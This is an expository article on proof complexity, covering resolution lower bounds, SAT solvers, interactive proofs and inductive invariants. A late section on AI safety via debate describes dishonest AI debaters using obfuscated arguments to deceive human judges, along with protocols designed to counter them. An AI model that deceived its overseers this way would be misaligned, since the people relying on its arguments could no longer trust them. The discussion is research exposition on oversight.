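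### Three pigeons and two holes

Resolution is probably the most studied of these systems. A resolution proof refutes a formula by starting from its clauses and deriving new ones with a single rule: from "A or x" and "B or not x", infer "A or B". The rule is valid because B must hold if x is true, and A must hold if x is false. Applying it to "x" and "not x" gives the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies, so deriving that clause completes the refutation. The checker only has to confirm that each clause comes from the formula or follows from two earlier clauses.

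The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, by which n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes if no two of them may share. To refute the claim that pigeons a, b and c fit into two holes, let a1 mean that pigeon a is in hole 1, and so on. The claim consists of nine clauses:

- Every pigeon has a hole: (a1 or a2), (b1 or b2), (c1 or c2).
- No two pigeons share hole 1: (not a1 or not b1), (not a1 or not c1), (not b1 or not c1).
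- No two pigeons share hole 2: (not a2 or not b2), (not a2 or not c2), (not b2 or not c2).

Eleven steps refute it.

| Step | New clause | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not a1 or b2 | (b1 or b2) and (not a1 or not b1) |
| 2 | not a1 or c2 | (c1 or c2) and (not a1 or not c1) |
| 3 | not a1 or not c2 | step 1 and (not b2 or not c2) |
| 4 | not a1 | steps 2 and 3 |
| 5 | a2 | step 4 and (a1 or a2) |
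| 6 | not b2 | step 5 and (not a2 or not b2) |
| 7 | not c2 | step 5 and (not a2 or not c2) |
| 8 | b1 | step 6 and (b1 or b2) |
| 9 | c1 | step 7 and (c1 or c2) |
| 10 | not c1 | step 8 and (not b1 or not c1) |
| 11 | empty clause | steps 9 and 10 |

Steps 1 to 4 show that pigeon a cannot be in hole 1, because b and c would then both need hole 2. The remaining steps place a in hole 2 and derive the same conflict for hole 1.

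### Haken's theorem and wide clauses

With n holes, the claim has n + 1 clauses about pigeons and n²(n + 1)/2 about holes, for a total of 505,101 clauses when n is 100. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution refutation of it has at least exp(Ω(n)) clauses, which means at least cⁿ for some fixed c greater than 1, once n is large enough.

Nordström (2015), in *On the Interplay Between Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*, describes later work showing that resolution refutations stay exponentially long however many pigeons are added, although the exponent gets smaller. He says this is because resolution cannot count. A person who can count can prove in one sentence that 101 pigeons do not fit into 100 holes, so the proof is enormous only for a checker that accepts nothing but resolution steps.

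Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson later found a general method for proving such bounds. The width of a clause is the number of variables and negated variables in it, and the width of a refutation is the width of its widest clause. Suppose a formula has N variables and its own clauses have width at most w₀. If every refutation has width at least w, then every refutation has a number of clauses S that satisfies

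S ≥ exp(Ω((w − w₀)² / N)).

The proof turns a short refutation into a narrow one. A clause is fat if its width exceeds a threshold d. There are 2N variables and negated variables, so at least one of them, x, occurs in at least a d/(2N) fraction of the fat clauses. Setting x to true satisfies those clauses, and they drop out of the refutation. Repeating this step about (2N/d) ln S times removes every fat clause.

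Each round adds one to the width. If the formula with x set to true has a refutation of width k − 1, then putting "not x" back into its clauses gives a width-k derivation of "not x" from the original formula. Resolving "not x" with the original clauses removes x from them, which leaves the formula with x set to false. That formula has one fewer variable, so the same argument gives it a narrow refutation. The total width is therefore at most about w₀ + d + (2N/d) ln S. Setting d to about √(N ln S) makes this w₀ + O(√(N ln S)), and solving for S gives the theorem.

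The theorem gives no useful lower bound when applied directly to the pigeonhole formula, which has about n² variables and needs clauses of width only about n. We can fix this by allowing each pigeon only a few of the holes and setting its other variables to false, which leaves only a constant multiple of n variables. Setting variables never makes a refutation longer, so a lower bound for this smaller formula also holds for the full one.

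It still needs wide clauses if the allowed pairs form an expander, a sparse graph in which every set S of up to r pigeons has many holes that are each open to only one pigeon in S, where r is a fixed fraction of n. Let a clause's score be the smallest number of pigeons whose "has a hole" clauses, together with the rule against sharing, imply it. The formula's own clauses score at most 1. The empty clause scores more than r, because any r pigeons can have separate holes. A clause derived from two others scores at most the sum of their scores, so any derivation of the empty clause includes a clause C with a score between r/2 and r.

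Let S be a smallest set of pigeons that implies C, and let h be a hole that only one pigeon p in S may use. Because S is smallest, some assignment gives a hole to every pigeon in S except p and makes C false. If C did not mention h, we could put p in h, removing any pigeon from outside S that was there, and C would still be false. But every pigeon in S would then have a hole, so C would have to be true. C therefore mentions every such hole, so its width is proportional to n. Since w and N are both proportional to n, the exponent (w − w₀)²/N is too.

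A formula can need wide clauses and still have a short refutation. One example is the principle that every finite ordered set has a minimal element. Balakrishnan Krishnamurthy conjectured in 1985 that resolution needs long proofs of it. In 1996 Gunnar Stålmarck found refutations whose length is proportional to the size of the formula. Nordström explains that they still need clauses whose width grows as the cube root of that size.

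These bounds matter to engineers because of SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a formula is satisfiable. Beame, in *CSE 599S Course Notes*, notes that any correct algorithm for this task is also a proof system, since a record of a failed search proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. The best solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL): they guess values, and after each contradiction they add a clause that prevents its recurrence. Resolution can derive every added clause, so a run that ends in "unsatisfiable" contains a resolution refutation and takes at least as many steps as the shortest one. Nordström reports that solvers often handle industrial formulas with millions of variables in nearly linear time, but fail on some specially built formulas with a few hundred.

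### Stronger systems

Proof system A polynomially simulates proof system B if an efficient algorithm can convert B's proofs into A's. A lower bound for the stronger system, A, then applies to B too, but not vice versa.

The cutting planes proof system can express counting arguments. Each line of a proof is a linear inequality, and the rules allow adding inequalities, multiplying them by positive integers, and dividing them with rounding. In the example with three pigeons, the clauses about hole 1 become a1 + b1 ≤ 1, a1 + c1 ≤ 1 and b1 + c1 ≤ 1. Their sum is 2(a1 + b1 + c1) ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 and rounding down gives a1 + b1 + c1 ≤ 1. The same steps work for hole 2, so at most two of the six variables are 1. But each pigeon needs a hole, so at least three must be 1, which is a contradiction. For n holes, this argument takes polynomially many steps.

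Frege systems are the propositional proof systems found in logic textbooks. Each line of a proof can be any propositional formula, and the system has a fixed, finite list of rules, such as inferring B from A and "A implies B". In a bounded-depth Frege system, the formulas may alternate between "and", "or" and "not" only a fixed number of times. An extended Frege proof may also introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a formula, which can make the proof much shorter when the formula occurs often.

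| System | What a line may be | Superpolynomial lower bound proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | A clause | Yes, exponential |
| Cutting planes | A linear inequality with whole-number coefficients | Yes, exponential |
| Bounded-depth Frege | A formula with a fixed number of alternations | Yes, exponential |
| Bounded-depth Frege with modular counting | The same, with a connective that counts true inputs modulo a fixed prime | No |
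| Frege | Any formula | No |
| Extended Frege | Any formula, with abbreviations | No |

Frege systems polynomially simulate every system above them in the table. Akbar Tabatabai and Jalali (2026) write in *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* that, after decades of research, all known techniques for proving lower bounds still fail on Frege systems. The pigeonhole principle does not help, because Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that Frege systems have polynomial-size proofs of it. Akbar Tabatabai and Jalali instead weaken the logic by removing the contraction rule, which lets a proof use one assumption more than once. They found formulas that have polynomial-size proofs in an ordinary calculus but need exponentially long proofs without this rule.

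Results from the 1980s show that fixed-depth circuits that can count modulo a prime need exponential size to compute certain simple functions. Krajíček (2026) writes that researchers have been trying for more than thirty years to prove a similar lower bound for proofs in bounded-depth Frege with modular counting.

In September 2026, Krajíček reduced the pigeonhole case to a question about search trees. A random partial assignment puts most pigeons into holes and leaves a few pigeons and holes free. The tree must find a free pigeon and a free hole by querying the values of low-degree polynomials in the pigeon variables. The answers are consistent under addition but not always under multiplication. If every such tree fails with more than a tiny probability, then the pigeonhole formulas have no short refutations in this system. Krajíček thinks this condition may well hold, but he has not proved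 it.

*Efficient Adversaries* (Khaniki, Pich and Sokolov, 2026) offers a possible reason why progress stops where it does. It describes a game in which an adversary claims that an unsatisfiable formula has a satisfying assignment and must answer questions about other formulas without contradicting himself. Several major known bounds, including the one for the pigeonhole principle in bounded-depth Frege, give an efficient way to produce his answers. For extended Frege, a similarly constructive bound on certain formulas about circuit size would yield an efficient algorithm for a task that researchers believe is hard. This conclusion depends on a further assumption about what extended Frege can prove, and it does not rule out less constructive bounds.

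### Multiplication is associative

Grade-school multiplication satisfies (xy)z = x(yz). A counterexample for n-bit numbers would consist of three such numbers, or 192 bits for n = 64, and a checker would need four multiplications to confirm it. There is no counterexample, of course. Liew (2026), in *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution*, proves that every resolution proof of this fact has at least

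2^(Ω((n / log n)^(1/4)))

clauses, when the formula describes the multiplication circuits gate by gate.

SAT solvers are bad at multiplication, which hampers the verification of arithmetic hardware, cryptographic code and smart contracts. On multiplier benchmarks submitted to the 2025 SAT Competition, the modern solver Kissat did no better than the twenty-year-old MiniSat. All the major solvers for computer arithmetic therefore rewrite products into a standard order first, so that the SAT solver inside them does not have to handle associativity. Liew's proof ruled out the possibility that short refutations existed and the solvers were missing them.

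Liew's formula contains two circuits, one for (xy)z and one for x(yz), and clauses that require their outputs to differ in some bit. He shows that a refutation of this formula contains a refutation of a relative of the pigeonhole principle. His construction uses large graphs, but two pigeons and one hole are enough to see how it works. Let p be 1 if the first pigeon takes the hole and 0 otherwise, and let q be the same for the second. Set

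x = 17, y = 256p + 16q, z = 1.

Then xy = 4096p + 256(p + q) + 16q, so the coefficient of 256 is the number of pigeons in the hole. Fixing that coefficient to 1 requires exactly one pigeon to be in the hole. The other inner product is yz = 256p + 16q, and fixing both of its coefficients to 1 requires both pigeons to be in the hole. If both requirements held, (xy)z would contain 256 once and x(yz) would contain it twice, so multiplication would not be associative.

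In the general construction, x has a 1 at a position i for each of m + 1 pigeons, z has a 1 at a position k for each of m holes, and y has a free bit at position K − i − k for each allowed pair, where K is fixed. When the circuit multiplies x by y, the pair's bit lands in column i + (K − i − k) = K − k, which depends only on the hole, so the circuit adds up all the bits for one hole in the same column. When it multiplies y by z, it adds up the bits for each pigeon in the same way. In the outer products, column K contains m ones on one side and m + 1 on the other.

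The occupied columns are far enough apart that no carry runs from one into the next. To keep unrelated bits from landing in the same column, Liew takes the columns' positions from a Golomb ruler, a set of marks in which no two pairs are the same distance apart. The ruler takes up space, so m pigeons need about m⁴ log m bits, which gives the exponent 1/4. Dmitry Itsykson, Mikhail Slabodkin and Dmitry Sokolov had already proved that, for suitable sparse graphs, resolution needs exponentially many clauses to refute a perfect matching between m + 1 pigeons and m holes. Their bound also applies here, because setting some bits to constants does not lengthen a refutation and translating the rest changes its length by only a constant factor.

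The same construction works for bounded-depth Frege. Johan Håstad recently proved a lower bound in that system for matchings on a square grid with an odd number of points. Liew uses it to derive a lower bound of exp(n^(γ/d)) on the size of proofs of depth d, where γ is a positive constant.

The theorem covers the array and Wallace-tree multipliers that solvers normally use, and multiplication that keeps only the lowest n bits, as computers do. It does not cover Booth multipliers or faster methods such as Karatsuba's. It also proves nothing useful about numbers of the size that computers actually multiply. If the hidden constant were 1, the bound would be between three and four clauses for n = 64, and about 32,000 for numbers a million bits long, which is fewer clauses than the formula itself has. Liew acknowledges that the bound is not concrete at 64 bits. The theorem does establish that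 no improvement in search heuristics can prevent exponential growth for a CDCL solver on this family.

In 2016 Armin Biere conjectured that even the commutativity of multiplication, xy = yx, needs exponentially large resolution proofs. Paul Beame and Liew refuted this in 2019 with proofs of size O(n⁶ log n), and they found proofs of the same size for x(y + z) = xy + xz. Solvers do not find these proofs, even with substantial guidance. Finding them would help little, because n⁶ log n is already about 400 billion for n = 64. Although the bound is polynomial, proving these identities in resolution is therefore also impractical, and Liew conjectures that no resolution proofs of them are substantially shorter.

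Associativity has short proofs in the proof system based on set theory, because one can prove for all n that multiplication is associative and that the circuits multiply correctly, and then apply the result to any particular n. It is not known whether associativity also has short proofs in cutting planes. Liew's reduction gives no lower bound for cutting planes because the matching principle has small proofs there, but he conjectures that associativity is hard for that system as well.

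### Finding proofs, and finding errors in them

A short proof that exists may still be hard to find. A proof system is automatable if some algorithm finds a proof of every provable formula in time polynomial in the length of the formula and its shortest proof. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that resolution is not automatable unless P = NP. Arteche, Atserias and colleagues (2025), in *The Proof Analysis Problem*, explain how the argument works. From any formula φ, one constructs a second formula, Ref(φ), which states that φ has a resolution refutation of a certain polynomial size. There are two cases:

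- If φ is satisfiable, it has no refutation, so Ref(φ) is unsatisfiable. Pavel Pudlák had shown in 2003 how to build a short refutation of Ref(φ) from an assignment that satisfies φ.
- If φ is unsatisfiable, Ref(φ) has no resolution refutation of less than exponential size.

If an algorithm could always find nearly shortest refutations quickly, we could run it on Ref(φ) for a polynomial number of steps. φ would be satisfiable exactly when the algorithm found a refutation within that limit. This would decide satisfiability in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. P ≠ NP is the weakest assumption that could rule out such an algorithm, because if P = NP, every proof system is automatable.

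Arteche, Atserias and colleagues also showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can extract an assignment satisfying φ from any short resolution refutation of Ref(φ). Unless P = NP, the assignment cannot always be extracted efficiently from extended Frege proofs, so this approach does not show that searching for extended Frege proofs is NP-hard. The evidence that this search is hard comes from cryptographic assumptions. For bounded-depth Frege, it is still open whether proof search is NP-hard for formulas made of clauses. Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues (2026), in *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege*, give evidence that the basic Atserias–Müller method will not settle this question.

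Lower bounds also let us reject some proofs without reading them. A resolution refutation of the pigeonhole formula with fewer clauses than Haken's theorem requires must contain an invalid step. In *Finding Bugs in Short Proofs* (STOC, June 2026), Li, Li and Ren study how hard it is to find that step. The claim that every step of a proof is valid is itself a correctness claim, and the number of an invalid line is a short certificate that the claim is false. A checker needs to read only that line and the two lines it supposedly follows from.

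But the proof may have exponentially many lines, and someone who reads only a tiny part of it has no general way to find the bad line. Li and colleagues show that for Haken's theorem, and for many other lower bounds on the size of resolution proofs, this search is exactly as hard as the problems in a class they call rwPHP(PLS). The class is a randomised extension of local search, which keeps moving to a better neighbour until there is none and can take a very long time. They also prove that every lower bound on resolution size leads to a search problem at least this hard.

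### Certificates on disk

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is to find the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to show that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 have such a colouring and the numbers from 1 to 7,825 do not. The colouring takes 7,824 bits, less than a kilobyte, and a computer can check it against every triple in an instant. The proof that no colouring reaches 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times the size of the colouring. Solving the problem took about two days on 800 processor cores.

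The size of this file is not a lower bound on the length of a proof. Heule and his colleagues reduced it to a 68-gigabyte certificate, from which anyone can reconstruct the full proof before checking it. Nobody has ruled out a human argument of a few pages. The proof's format, DRAT, allows steps that resolution does not, including introducing new variables as abbreviations. This makes it about as strong as extended Frege, and researchers have no superpolynomial lower bound for any family of formulas in either system. A checker that can ask questions and toss coins might not need to read so large a file.

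For small formulas, researchers can measure how much longer a solver's proof is than the shortest one. *How to Discover Short, Shorter, and the Shortest Proofs of Unsatisfiability* (Sidorov, van der Linden and colleagues, August 2026) presents an algorithm that searches for the shortest resolution proof. The algorithm discards a partial proof as soon as a lower bound shows that it cannot lead to a proof shorter than the best found so far. The paper compares the results with proofs from CaDiCaL, a leading solver, after another program had removed all unused steps from CaDiCaL's proofs. On small random formulas, a quarter of CaDiCaL's proofs were still at least 50 percent longer than the shortest possible.

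They also took formulas from the SAT Competitions of 2002 to 2025 that CaDiCaL can refute within fifteen seconds. The algorithm typically shortened these proofs by 15 to 50 percent, but did so consistently only for a few special classes of formula. It halved the proof length for half of the available formulas from planning problems. The superfluous steps were already gone, so the savings came from different chains of reasoning. The reductions are modest, and results on easy formulas do not show how much shorter the proofs of hard ones could be. An earlier exact method could handle only about a dozen clauses. Sidorov and colleagues find the shortest proofs for twice as many of the minimally unsatisfiable formulas, but the theorem of Atserias and Müller rules out an efficient method for all formulas unless P = NP.

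## What interaction and randomness can certify

Haken's theorem, Liew's theorem and the 200-terabyte file all concern written proofs, which a checker reads from start to finish. In an interactive proof, the checker instead asks random questions of a prover, who may have unlimited computing power and may lie, and then accepts or rejects. László Babai introduced such proofs in 1985, as did Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff.

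The checker must still run in polynomial time, but it may now err with a small probability. An honest prover must be able to convince it of every true claim. If the claim is false, no prover may convince the checker with more than a small probability. An ordinary certificate is the special case in which the prover sends one message and the checker never errs.

### The sum-check protocol

The formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁) and (not x₂)" is unsatisfiable. To prove this by sum-check, we first turn it into a polynomial, writing "not x" as 1 − x, "x and y" as xy, and "x or y" as x + y − xy:

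g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂).

When both variables are 0 or 1, g is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. The sum of g over the four assignments is therefore the number of satisfying assignments, which the prover claims is 0. All arithmetic is modulo 101.

The prover first sums g over x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, leaving x₁ as a variable, and sends the result. The checker tests it, replaces x₁ with a random number, here 7, and asks for the polynomial in x₂ that remains.

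| Round | Prover sends | Checker confirms | Checker picks | Value there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁(1 − x₁) | The values at 0 and 1 add up to 0 | x₁ = 7 | −42, or 59 |
| 2 | 65x₂² + 78x₂ + 59 | The values at 0 and 1 add up to 59 | x₂ = 5 | 54 |

Finally, the checker calculates g(7, 5) from the formula itself. This is (−23)(−6)(−4) = −552, which is 54 modulo 101, so it accepts.

Suppose the last clause is missing. The formula is then true for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and the correct first polynomial is 1 − x₁², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. A prover who still claims that the sum is 0 must send a different polynomial, such as x₁(1 − x₁). The two polynomials agree only at x₁ = 1. If the checker picks 7, the prover is committed to 59, while the true value is 53. The prover now needs a second false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 59, such as 42x₂ + 59. This agrees with the correct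 polynomial, 36x₂ + 59, only at x₂ = 0. If the checker picks 5, the prover's polynomial gives 67 and the formula gives 37, so the checker rejects.

Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. In this example the degree is at most 2 in each variable, so a false claim survives each round with probability at most 2/101, and the checker is wrong with probability at most 4/101. The checker must reject any polynomial of higher degree, and it must pick each number only after receiving the polynomial. A prover who knew the checker would pick 7 could send a false polynomial that is correct at 7. A transcript of the conversation need not convince anyone else, because the prover and the checker could have agreed on the numbers beforehand.

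For n variables, the prime must exceed 2ⁿ. With a smaller prime such as 101, a formula with exactly 101 satisfying assignments would also give the sum 0. The prover can supply a suitable prime along with a Pratt certificate that it is prime. For a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses of three variables each, the polynomials have at most 1,390 coefficients in total, which take up about 18 kilobytes. The chance of error is about one in 10²⁷.

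Testing random assignments would not give this assurance, just as random tests miss the flaw in a single-exception network. Sum-check works because a false low-degree polynomial differs from the correct one at almost every point, even if the original claim is wrong about only one assignment.

### What interactive proofs can and cannot reach

Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) proved in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* that every question in coNP has an interactive proof. This surprised most theorists, who had believed interactive proofs could certify little beyond NP. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had even constructed an oracle under which some coNP questions have no interactive proof. The new method avoids this obstacle because it uses the formula itself, which an oracle would hide.

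Their protocol certifies the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones, which for a bipartite graph counts the matchings that include every vertex. For the ward with four nurses and four shifts, the permanent is 0. The permanent of a matrix is a weighted sum of the permanents of smaller matrices, so a claim about one matrix becomes several claims about smaller ones. The checker merges two claims, about matrices C and D, by asking for the permanent of C + x(D − C) as a polynomial in x and testing it at a random x. Babai and Fortnow, and Adi Shamir, later found versions that count satisfying assignments directly, as in the example above.

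In *IP = PSPACE*, Shamir (1992) extended the result to PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and coNP, because a computer can try all assignments one after another in the same memory. It also contains questions with many alternations, such as "is there an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ …?". Shamir replaced "for every" with a product over the values 0 and 1. Repeated products would make the polynomial's degree grow too large, so he added dummy variables to keep it low. No question outside PSPACE has an interactive proof.

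Sum-check takes one round per variable, and there is evidence that a few rounds are not enough. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos showed in 1987 that if a constant number of rounds were enough for every coNP question, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to a low level, which most theorists consider unlikely. This hierarchy is a sequence of ever larger classes built on NP and coNP. Selman and Sengupta (2004) proved that the corresponding hierarchy for exponential time would collapse if the number of rounds needed for every coNP question were bounded by a power of log n. Under plausible assumptions about circuit size, constant-round proofs can certify only what ordinary certificates can.

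### One message and a few coin tosses

In a Merlin–Arthur proof, the prover, Merlin, sends a single message, and the checker, Arthur, then tosses coins to test it. Lund and colleagues call such proofs publishable, because someone can write them down now and others can check them years later without the prover's help.

*Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (Williams, 2016) gives proofs of this kind for unsatisfiability, of length about 2^(n/2) for n variables. The protocol splits the variables into two halves. For each of the 2^(n/2) assignments to the first half, Merlin counts the ways to complete it to a satisfying assignment. He sends a polynomial in one variable whose values at 2^(n/2) agreed points are these counts. Arthur picks a random point, computes the correct value there by summing over the assignments to the second half, and compares it with the value of Merlin's polynomial.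 If they match, he evaluates the polynomial at the agreed points and adds up the counts. The formula is unsatisfiable if the total is 0.

For 100 variables, Merlin's polynomial has at least 2⁵⁰ coefficients, or about 10¹⁵, so the proof is still far too long to be practical. But the protocol refuted a randomised version of NSETH that Carmosino and colleagues had proposed. The saving depends on Arthur tossing coins, because trying every outcome would take him about 2ⁿ steps again. With c rounds, the proof length and checking time fall to about 2^(n/(c + 1)), so nine rounds reduce the exponential factor for 100 variables to 2¹⁰.

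If the algorithms that refute ETH are correct, they beat Williams's 2^(n/2) bound for large formulas with clauses of a fixed length. For clauses of any length, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) still cites his bound.

If the permanent had small circuits, Merlin could send those circuits as his message for every formula of a given size. Arthur would check them by comparing the permanents of larger and smaller matrices, then use them in place of a prover. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) shows that either such a protocol takes 2^(O(n/log n)) time for formulas with three variables per clause and a number of clauses proportional to the number of variables, or the permanent of an N-by-N matrix requires circuits of size 2^(Ω(N/log N)) for infinitely many N. If the proofs of VP ≠ VNP from November 2026 are correct, this method cannot give messages of polynomial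 length, because the permanent is one of the polynomials they show to be hard.

### The prover's work

In the first round of sum-check for 100 variables, the obvious method has the prover add 2⁹⁹ terms for each value of x₁. No prover can always finish in polynomial time unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, because a checker could run such a prover itself. The standard provers are slow even on easy formulas, since they go through the whole truth table when a SAT solver would refute the formula at once.

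*A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024; journal version May 2026) presents a protocol whose prover takes at most polynomially longer than a version of the Davis–Putnam procedure. Davis–Putnam, a method from 1960, eliminates one variable at a time. To eliminate x, it resolves every clause that contains x with every clause that contains "not x", then deletes the clauses that mention x. An unsatisfiable formula eventually produces the empty clause.

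In the protocol of Czerner and colleagues, the prover runs the procedure and then makes a claim about the value of the last formula's polynomial at a random point. Each round reduces this to a claim about the formula before it, until the checker can evaluate the original formula directly. This requires the polynomial after each step to be determined by the one before it. The usual translation of formulas into polynomials fails because it merges the coefficients for x and "not x". Czerner and colleagues instead write x as 1 − x, "not x" as x³, "or" as multiplication and "and" as addition, so that a value of 0 means "satisfied". A formula then has the form a₃x³ + a₁x + a₀, and eliminating x turns this into −a₃a₁ + a₁ + a₀.

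For example, the clauses (x or y) and (not x or z) become (1 − x)(1 − y) + x³(1 − z). Here a₃ = 1 − z, a₁ = −(1 − y) and a₀ = 1 − y, so the rule gives (1 − y)(1 − z). This is the polynomial for (y or z), the clause that resolution derives.

Czerner and colleagues tested the protocol on 108 unsatisfiable formulas from 15 families, including the pigeonhole principle. Their prover solved 79 of them within 20 minutes each. The protocol slowed the prover by a nearly constant factor compared with running Davis–Putnam and writing out its resolution proof, though the prover's memory use grew quadratically. Checking all 79 formulas took about one ten-thousandth of the time needed to check the written proofs. The amount of data sent grew roughly as the fifth root of the length of the written proof. If that trend continued, a few kilobytes of data could replace a petabyte of written proof, but these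 formulas were far too small to test this.

Kissat, a modern solver, solved the formulas about 100,000 times faster than the interactive prover. Checking Kissat's DRAT certificates took about ten times longer than the interactive check, but the longest took only 347 milliseconds, and a newer certificate format might remove the difference. Nobody has found a similar interactive protocol for the clause-learning methods that modern solvers use. By Haken's theorem, any prover based on resolution still needs exponential time for the pigeonhole formulas, although its checker does not.

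### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a related way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge directly. Two systems take turns making short statements for opposing answers, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. If one debater falsely claims that a sorting network is correct, the other can name an input on which it fails, and the judge only has to run that input. With more turns, debaters can settle claims with many alternations of "there is" and "for every". The paper shows that under optimal play, a polynomial-time judge can answer any question in PSPACE, but only those in NP if it receives a single argument.

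"AI Safety via Debate" describes an experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two competing agents chose the pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. The experiment did not test human judges or long arguments.

A second prover is useful when a claim depends on human judgement, even though one prover is enough for PSPACE by Shamir's theorem. With one prover, the sum-check checker must evaluate a formula at points such as (7, 5). There is no formula for whether a person finds a passage acceptable, and nobody can ask the person about a point between "yes" and "no". Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, treat human judgement as an oracle. The debate theorem still holds when the computation can consult any oracle, while the single-prover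 theorem fails for some.

Optimal play is a strong assumption. If a hundred-wire network fails on only one string, the honest debater has to find that string. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest side can win by simulating only polynomially many steps of an AI system, even if the dishonest side simulates exponentially many. The protocols also cover systems that behave randomly. But they cannot settle every coNP claim this way unless such claims are already easy to decide, because if the side that was right always had an efficient winning strategy, a computer could play both sides and see who won.

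An efficient honest debater may also lose to an argument whose flaw it cannot find. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments" problem in 2020. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into many subclaims. At least one must be false, but the opponent cannot tell which. A reader faces the same difficulty with a resolution refutation that is too short to be valid.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras respond to this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, Alice, splits the claim into subclaims, and the other, Bob, only assigns a probability to each. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If Bob knows that one of 100 subclaims is false but not which, he can give each a 99 percent probability of being true. Alice gains little by challenging one of these estimates if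 she doesn't know which subclaim is false either.

An honest Bob can win against any incorrect argument from a dishonest Alice. An honest Alice can win with a correct argument only if it is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates do not change the verdict. Without stability, the protocol may reject correct answers, but an honest Bob still prevents it from accepting false ones.

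*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses success in debate as part of an argument that a system is honest. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), that argument also depends on assumptions about training and deployment, and honest debaters could still disclose information they should keep confidential.

Chen and colleagues think the assumptions behind debate may be unrealistic. Both systems must have an incentive to debate and be equally able, and one of them must be truthful. Irving and colleagues had already acknowledged that the last condition depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Chen and colleagues therefore return to a single prover, but Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved that no single-prover method works for every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer, the checker has to verify all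 of them.

The solution is to restrict the computations. One protocol needs only one question to the oracle if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Any database can be converted into this form, but human judgement has no known structure of this kind. Another protocol works for robust computations, whose result stays the same when a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. It needs a number of questions proportional to 1/ε and is secure against provers limited to polynomial time. If the verdict on a contract could tolerate 1 percent wrong answers, the protocol would need roughly hundreds of human judgements, however long the contract was.

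The claim that every passage of a contract is acceptable is not robust, because a single bad passage makes it false. If one passage in 10,000 is bad, a hundred random spot checks find it only 1 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with careless judgements, but a contract with one bad passage still differs from a sound one in only one place. In a debate, one human judgement is enough to expose the bad passage if the opponent can find it and is willing to point it out.

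## Inductive invariants as certificates of correctness

A circuit or program may run for billions of steps before it first fails. The usual certificate that it never fails is an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

### Three conditions

A transition system has a set of states and a rule that determines which states can follow which in one step. Some states are initial and some are bad. The system is safe if no run from an initial state ever reaches a bad one. A condition I on states is an inductive invariant if it meets three conditions:

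- Start: I holds in every initial state.
- Step: if I holds in a state, it also holds in every state that can come next.
- Safety: I fails in every bad state.

A system with such an invariant is safe. The invariant holds at the start and every step preserves it, so it holds in every state the system reaches, and no bad state satisfies it.

A four-bit counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, going from 14 back to 0. The claim is that it never shows 7.

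| Candidate for I | Start | Step | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value is not 7 | Holds | Fails: 5 leads to 7 | Holds |
| The value is below 7 | Holds | Fails: 6 leads to 8 | Holds |
| Any value at all | Holds | Holds | Fails: 7 is allowed |
| The value is even | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The claim "the value is not 7" is true of every state the counter reaches, but it is not inductive. The step condition covers all states that satisfy I, including ones the counter never reaches, such as 5, and a step from 5 leads to 7. The stronger claim "the value is even" is inductive.

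A list of all the reachable states is also an inductive invariant, so every safe system with finitely many states has one. For this counter the list has eight numbers, and for an n-bit counter it has 2ⁿ⁻¹, or about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ when n = 64. The invariant "the value is even" stays short for any n because it only requires the last bit to be 0.

An invariant can also be simpler than an exact description of the reachable values. If the counter added 4 at each step, it would show only 0, 4, 8 and 12, but "the value is even" would still certify that it never shows 7.

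The same three conditions apply to loops in programs. Suppose a loop repeats a block of code S as long as B is true, P describes the states before the loop, and Q should be true after it. Then P must imply the invariant I, running S from a state that satisfies I and B must lead to a state that satisfies I, and "I and not B" must imply Q.

### What the checker still has to prove

An invariant replaces a claim about runs of any length with a claim about single steps. That claim still covers every state, and a system with n bits has 2ⁿ states. A counterexample to the step condition is a step from a state that satisfies I to one that does not, and a checker can confirm it quickly. Deciding whether I is an inductive invariant is therefore a coNP problem.

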